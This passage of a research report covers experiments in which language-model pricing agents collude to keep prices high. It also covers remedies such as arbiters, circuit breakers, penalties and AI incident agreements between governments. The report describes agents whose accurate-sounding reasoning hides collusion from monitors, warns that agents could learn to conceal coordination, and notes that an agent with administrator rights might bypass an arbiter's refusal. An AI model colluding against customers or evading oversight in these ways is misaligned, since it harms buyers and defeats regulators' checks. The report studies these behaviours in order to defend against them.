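GPT-5 described the causes behind its prices more accurately than any other model, yet it kept prices well above the competitive level. In the two-seller tests of nine models, those that described causes more accurately did not collude significantly more or less, but nine models are too few to rule out a relationship. With three sellers, GPT-5's profit gain fell to 27% and Sonnet's to 36%, though individual runs varied a lot.

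A seller's explanation for not cutting its price can be accurate and sound innocent. It may write that a price cut would bring in customers now but lower everyone's profits later. This could be true, so a reader checking for false statements would find nothing wrong.

The paper's subtitle overstates its results by claiming that monitoring a model's reasoning cannot detect collusion. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified coordination from the Claude models' reasoning, because it included statements of cooperative intent. They also didn't measure how often a person or another model would spot collusion by reading the reasoning. Their measure of intent is also crude, since it counts two sellers holding the same high price as neutral. The experiment does show that checking reasoning for accuracy is different from checking for collusion, and that a regulator also needs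 to look at prices.

Reid and colleagues also warn that developers who train agents on what a monitor finds may teach the agents to hide their coordination from it.

### What the law accepts as proof

Evidence that sellers keep prices high doesn't prove that they broke the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. According to the 2024 paper by Hartline and colleagues, courts found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement in 1939 and 1946, but later decisions moved towards requiring one. A court can much more easily establish that sellers communicated than why each chose its price. Circumstantial evidence can still prove an agreement if it includes parallel prices and something else that tends to rule out independent decisions.

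Judges also worry about what remedy they could order. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Programs that separately learn to keep prices high therefore fall outside the Act. Agents that agree on a minimum price in a private channel look much more like conspirators, although it is less clear when an agent's promise counts as its owner's.

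EU law requires somewhat less. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even without a definite commitment. Firms may still adapt to what their rivals do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

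The court's 2016 *Eturas* judgment applied the rule to shared software. A Lithuanian booking platform had sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The court held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. Two programs that only monitor each other's public prices exchange no such message.

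Recent American legal action has also focused on shared software. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents. It could train its models on such data only if the data were at least a year old, and a court-appointed monitor would check compliance. The settlement would not affect a landlord's own program that learns from public rents.

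California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing tools that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using such a tool as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

One of the first cases under the law began in June 2026. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports that drivers accused companies including Walmart, BP and 7-Eleven of using a Kalibrate pricing tool that relied on shared confidential data. The companies run more than 1,700 filling stations in California. The complaint alleges that the tool raised petrol prices by up to 22 cents a gallon, and that each extra cent costs the state's drivers about $134 million a year. The allegations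 concern one shared tool, not separate programs that learned to keep prices high.

New York's 2025 law targets rent-setting software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends terms to them. A federal court has since blocked part of the law. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) describes the ruling as a complication for wider efforts to police automated pricing.

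None of these rules clearly covers sellers whose separate programs learn from public prices to stop undercutting one another. The regret audit would cover them if the law required every pricing program to pass it, whether or not sellers had agreed on prices. It would also offer an answer to Breyer's question, because a seller could be told to use an existing program that responds only to rivals' current prices. But the regulator would still have to work out each seller's true costs, and a seller with high prices would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

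## What can damp escalation and break up collusion?

Much of the damage from a feud between two agents may happen before anyone reads an alert, so most remedies have to work automatically. They limit how often and how far agents can act, or they change how agents respond to each other and what they gain from those responses. Nobody can impose such limits on rival governments, which have to rely on agreements instead.

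### An arbiter for a mobile network

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang tested an automatic remedy on a small 5G network with simulated radio signals. The network had 51 blocks of capacity and two groups of users, one that needed delays below 18 milliseconds and another that needed at least 8 megabits per second.

Every five seconds, a service agent checked both groups against their targets and gave two more blocks to any group that missed. An energy agent capped the total number of blocks, lowering the cap by two when less than 72% of the permitted capacity was in use and raising it by two when use passed 92%. The energy agent treated the first group's extra blocks as unused capacity and lowered the cap. This slowed responses, so the service agent asked for more blocks.

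Each run lasted six minutes and included two surges in traffic. The table gives averages over five runs. The figures for swings exclude the first 40 seconds. The percentages show how often each group missed its target.

| Set-up | Swing in the cap (blocks) | First group too slow | Second group starved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 0 | 83% | 0.6% |
| Service agent alone | 0 | 82% | 55% |
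| Both agents | 8.4 | 85% | 40% |
| Both agents and an arbiter | 0.4 | 93% | 0.3% |

The cap swung only when both agents ran without the arbiter, so the swings came from their interaction. The starvation was worst when the service agent worked alone and took capacity from the second group, so it did not come from that interaction.

The arbiter was a small program that had to approve every change. It rejected one if the groups' shares would exceed the cap, if an agent had changed the same setting in the previous eight seconds, or if the change was smaller than one block. The loop delay was about seven seconds, so the eight-second wait let agents see the effect of one change before making the next. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang proved that agents under such rules eventually settle on values within the limits, though not necessarily good ones.

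Of the 548 rejections, 537 were for exceeding the cap and 11 were for acting too soon. None were for changes that were too small, because both agents always moved in steps of two. The experiment is therefore good evidence for enforcing limits, but it hardly tests the rules on waiting time and minimum change size.

A minimum wait should matter more where agents overcorrect, as in the earlier shared server pool example, where two companies' agents turned a shortage of 80 servers into a surplus of 100. If an arbiter allowed only one order every four steps, the shortage would shrink to 60, 45 and then 34 without overshooting. But that would take 12 steps, and a real shortage might do damage in the meantime.

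The arbiter did not help the service that the first agent was supposed to protect. The test network was so noisy that delays usually exceeded the target in every set-up, but the result was worst with the arbiter. One reason may be that the first group needed a larger share and a higher cap together, but the arbiter could consider only one change at a time. Fixed settings with no agents did about as well for the second group and better for the first. The agents' main visible benefit was a cap that settled at about 44 blocks instead of 48, which should save some energy.

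The arbiter's checks take almost no time, so it can keep up with fast agents. But it has to control every route to the shared resource. These agents followed simple rules and had no other route. A language-model agent with administrator rights might look for a way around a refusal.

### Bargaining over a power grid

An arbiter can also look for a compromise. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes two Claude agents given conflicting goals on a simulated power grid. At an hour when electricity was expensive, one agent's goal was to save money by running diesel generators and discharging batteries, while the other's was to save fuel and charge the batteries for an emergency.

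The agents bargained directly, through a mediator agent, or through a formula that gave more weight to the agent that had conceded more. Over 20 trials, all three methods led to similar settings, with little diesel use and modest battery discharge. The cost-saving agent gave up diesel fairly readily because the batteries mattered more to its goal, so the result was not just an even compromise.

However, in one trial with the formula, the agents still disagreed after ten rounds because one would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them, so the system imposed the latest weighted average. Bargaining needs a fallback like this. It also needs enough time for several rounds of messages, which is reasonable for hourly grid settings but not for a fight that lasts seconds.

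### Halting everything at once

A circuit breaker halts all activity when a measure such as a price crosses a limit, as the five-second pause did in 2010. It can be used without knowing the agents' goals. Its main weakness is that traders may rush to act before it triggers.

Suppose a market closes for the day if prices fall 7%. Prices are down 6%, and a trader who needs cash thinks there is a 40% chance of a halt. Being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost the trader another 2% on average, so the trader will accept a discount of up to 0.4 × 2% = 0.8% to sell now. That sale pushes prices closer to the limit. If other traders now put the chance of a halt at 60%, they will accept a discount of up to 1.2%, and their sales will push prices down further.

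In a model from *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), price swings and trading rise sharply as the market nears a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The paper's data supported the model's predictions.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule like the one in the example. The rule closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise prices and contributed to volatility. China also limited how far each share could move in a day. On one measure in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), the pull of a share's upper limit on its price was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. That result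 comes from a small group of shares.

The evidence on price limits and trading halts is mixed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes earlier findings on price limits as controversial, and cites one study that found no evidence that lower limits just shift volatility to later trading. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that markets rarely hit their circuit breakers, so much of the research relies on models. In most of those models, halts do harm by delaying price changes, though in a few they have benefits.

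The design of a circuit breaker probably matters a lot. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect is weaker if the halt depends on how much prices are swinging rather than how far they have fallen. Shorter halts should also help, because a trader loses little by waiting five seconds but may lose a lot by waiting until the next day.

A shared server could, for example, freeze all permission changes after 20 account lockouts in a minute. The freeze could take effect at machine speed, but an agent that knew the limit might hurry to lock out its rivals first. The freeze would also block legitimate repairs. This kind of rule would do nothing about collusion, because agents that keep prices high and steady don't trigger a limit on sudden changes.

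### Forgiving one defection in three

An owner who does not control the shared system can still change how its own agent responds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that copy each other's last move can keep retaliating long after a single mistake. Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation but forgives some defections at random. The book Frozen Evolution gives the forgiveness rate as 30%. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), the rate is one third, the highest that doesn't reward cheating.

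Suppose A forgives each defection with probability *g*, and the game will continue for a long time. If B defects once and then cooperates again, it earns 5 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 2. In the next round A forgives B with probability *g*, so B expects 3*g* instead of 3, a loss of 3(1 − *g*). After that, A cooperates as before. Cheating once therefore gains B nothing when

3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2, that is, when *g* ≤ 1/3.

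B could instead defect in every round, earning an average of 5*g* + (1 − *g*) = 1 + 4*g* points. This exceeds the 3 points from cooperation only if *g* is above ½, so the stricter limit of one third applies.

When both agents forgive a third of defections, each answers a defection with probability 2/3, so the loop gain is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. A mistaken defection leads to two more on average. With one error per thousand moves, each player averages about 2.997 points a round, compared with 2.25 for plain tit-for-tat. If only one agent forgives, the gain is 2/3, which is still below 1, so one owner can end the feud without the other's consent.

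A forgiving player loses points when its rival cheats deliberately. If the rival defects every other round, the forgiving player's average falls from 3 points to about 2.2, while the rival still averages 3, no more than it would get by cooperating. The highest safe rate of forgiveness also falls when the game may end soon, to about 26% if there is a 90% chance of another round.

The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak found a related weakness when they studied how cooperation evolves. Discover reported that generous players could not establish themselves without help from harsher players, who later disappeared.

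Random forgiveness takes no time and doesn't require the agent to judge whether a move was an accident. But it cannot help an agent if a rival's first move locks it out permanently. It could also help a cartel, because sellers that forgive an accidental price cut return to high prices sooner.

### Asking a model to consider de-escalation

The owner of a language model can try to change its responses by adding a few words to its instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this in Rivera and colleagues' war game. A small model, Mistral 7B, played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, with ten runs for each version of the instructions. Actions scored from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and each country averaged 6.37 with the original instructions.

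Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the average by only 8%. Asking the model to write privately about how to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions lowered it by 28%, to 4.61. Asking it to write about de-escalation strategies lowered it the most, by 57% to 2.76, and no country took nuclear action in any of the ten runs.

Elbaum and Panter also lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average by 48%. The effect probably depends on what the model tends to do, since a model whose most likely choice is to attack could attack more consistently at a low temperature.

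The game still became more hostile over time. On the last day, the average was 11.1 with the original instructions and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt. The study also did not measure whether countries achieved their objectives, so the calmer ones may have given up something important. All eight countries received the new instructions, so the study did not test what happens when only one government's adviser receives them. A rival might exploit that government's restraint.

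Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested one small model in one game, which is too little evidence for that conclusion. Their results do show that an owner should try adding a few sentences about de-escalation to the prompt, which takes almost no effort, before assuming that a model's aggression is fixed.

### Making price cuts pay

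Damping helps end a feud, but colluding sellers are already in a stable arrangement. A remedy has to make that arrangement less attractive.

Slowing down rivals' responses makes collusion harder in theory, but the delay needed to prevent it can be very long. For two sellers that reprice daily with a discount factor of 0.9999, the earlier condition for collusion, δᵏ ≥ ½, holds for delays (k) of up to about 6,900 days, or 19 years.

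Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied platform rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. In theory, even simple versions can greatly benefit customers when the sellers are infinitely patient and trying to collude. But in simulations with Q-learning programs, low prices sometimes required rules that considered past behaviour and treated sellers differently. These rules stopped the programs from taking turns serving customers and splitting the profits.

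To see how past behaviour could matter, suppose two sellers split a monopoly profit of 1 a week equally. The platform gives the best position to whichever seller cuts its price first, and the rival can win it back only by going much lower. A small cut earns the first seller perhaps 0.9 a week instead of 0.5. The rival can't punish the cut by matching it, and a much deeper cut would cost the rival most of its profit.

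A platform can apply such a rule automatically at every price change. However, two sellers with the same price may get very different exposure, and some customers may not see the product they would have preferred. Johnson and colleagues find that the platform can gain too, but a platform that takes a percentage of each sale may not always want lower prices.

### Penalties work better than warnings

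A platform can also penalise signs of collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with two language-model sellers that chose how much of each of two products to supply. Such sellers can collude by dividing the market so that each concentrates on one product. The experiment used three models, alone and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules. The collusion level runs from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

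| Rules | Average collusion level | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in the instructions | 3.02 | 44% |
| Public rules with penalties | 1.82 | 6% |

The ban made no reliable difference, and with two GPT-5 Mini sellers the average level rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Under the public rules, a program checked each round for warning signs such as one seller dominating a product. A seller first received a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension, but it could earn back its good standing.

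For such a penalty to deter a seller that cares only about profit, its cost times the chance of incurring it must at least equal the gain from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 100 a round and the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty must be at least 400.

The penalties did not stop all attempts to collude. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs needed at least one warning or penalty. The results may overstate the benefit, because the warning signs included market concentration and specialisation, which also determined the collusion level. A seller that learned to avoid those signs would automatically score better. Combined profits fell by 16%, but the fines presumably caused part of that drop.

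In September 2026, Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek sellers. The table shows the results of seven runs per remedy for sellers given the cautious instructions from Fish and colleagues' experiment. The third column shows how far the average price had moved from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%).

| Remedy | Average price | Share of the gap | Runs above the competitive price |
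|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.58 | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 8% | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.33 | −37% | 0 of 7 |

The penalty increased with how long a seller had overcharged and with average prices. Garra did not tell the sellers about it, so they saw only that their profits were lower. Their written plans contained no clear sign that they had worked out why. A penalty can therefore change a seller's prices even if the seller doesn't understand the rule.

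The extra seller had the largest effect, even though it drew its prices at random from around the old competitive price of 1.47 and didn't try to undercut anyone. Adding it lowered the competitive price to about 1.38, and the other two sellers charged even less. But a regulator can't easily add a real competitor to a market, and sellers that can't cover their costs may leave.

Seven runs with one model are weak evidence for the exact numbers, but both studies found that penalties worked better than asking for restraint. Asking may have worked better in Elbaum and Panter's war game because the game's instructions didn't reward escalation the way a profit goal rewards high prices. If so, asking will work worst where the model's owner gains from a lack of restraint.

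Like the regret audit, the hidden penalty requires a regulator to know the sellers' costs. The regulator would also have to act quickly. A platform could calculate penalties after every round, as in these experiments, but a competition authority that has to prove its case in court could take years.

### Rules at sea and rules for machines

Rival armed forces have no platform owner to set limits or impose penalties, but their governments can agree on how the forces should behave when they meet. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years of collisions and dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. The agreement forbids mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also requires ships near each other to signal what they are doing, and provides for regular meetings to review incidents.

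The agreement did not limit the number of ships. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) distinguish such confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation, from arms control, which sets limits. They suggest it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out how they want to use AI.

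Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz have proposed a similar incidents agreement for autonomous systems. Before a drone leaves port, programmers could give it rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from other vessels or not aiming at them, which it would apply as fast as it acts. But they would have to replace vague rules, which a captain can interpret using judgement, with exact instructions for situations that nobody may have foreseen.

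Compliance is easier to verify when an agreement limits what systems do rather than what software they run. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a nuclear treaty measured neutron emissions to tell apart two missiles that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do. But radar shows when a drone comes too close, whatever software it runs. An agreement on cyber agents would lack this advantage because it is often hard to tell who launched a cyber attack.

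### What a hotline can still do

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. A line like this is too slow to stop two programs that respond to each other every second.

A hotline call could still affect what the governments do next. One leader might explain that an attack was a malfunction before the other orders a response. But a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing, so the call is more useful if the caller can back up the explanation, for example by visibly shutting down the system.

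In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), either government could then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The proposals include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, human control over serious cyberattacks, and putting nuclear systems off limits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

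Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American text covers "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", and the Chinese text covers "AI incidents". These terms could ordinarily mean very different things, but the report explains that President Trump prefers the first term for AI in general. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argue that the two sides need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

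### Human control and the Geneva decision

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both leaders affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The American national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the United States and China had made this statement.

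If both sides keep to the statement, a fast exchange between machines can't become nuclear without a person stopping to decide. But the statement would not prevent the exchange itself, and it includes no way to verify compliance.

Broader rules for autonomous weapons are further away. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not agree to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The talks require consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of opposing stronger language.

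Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, but suggests that countries may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear questions. In the meantime, the Geneva decision leaves governments free to choose how quickly and how strongly their autonomous weapons respond to one another.
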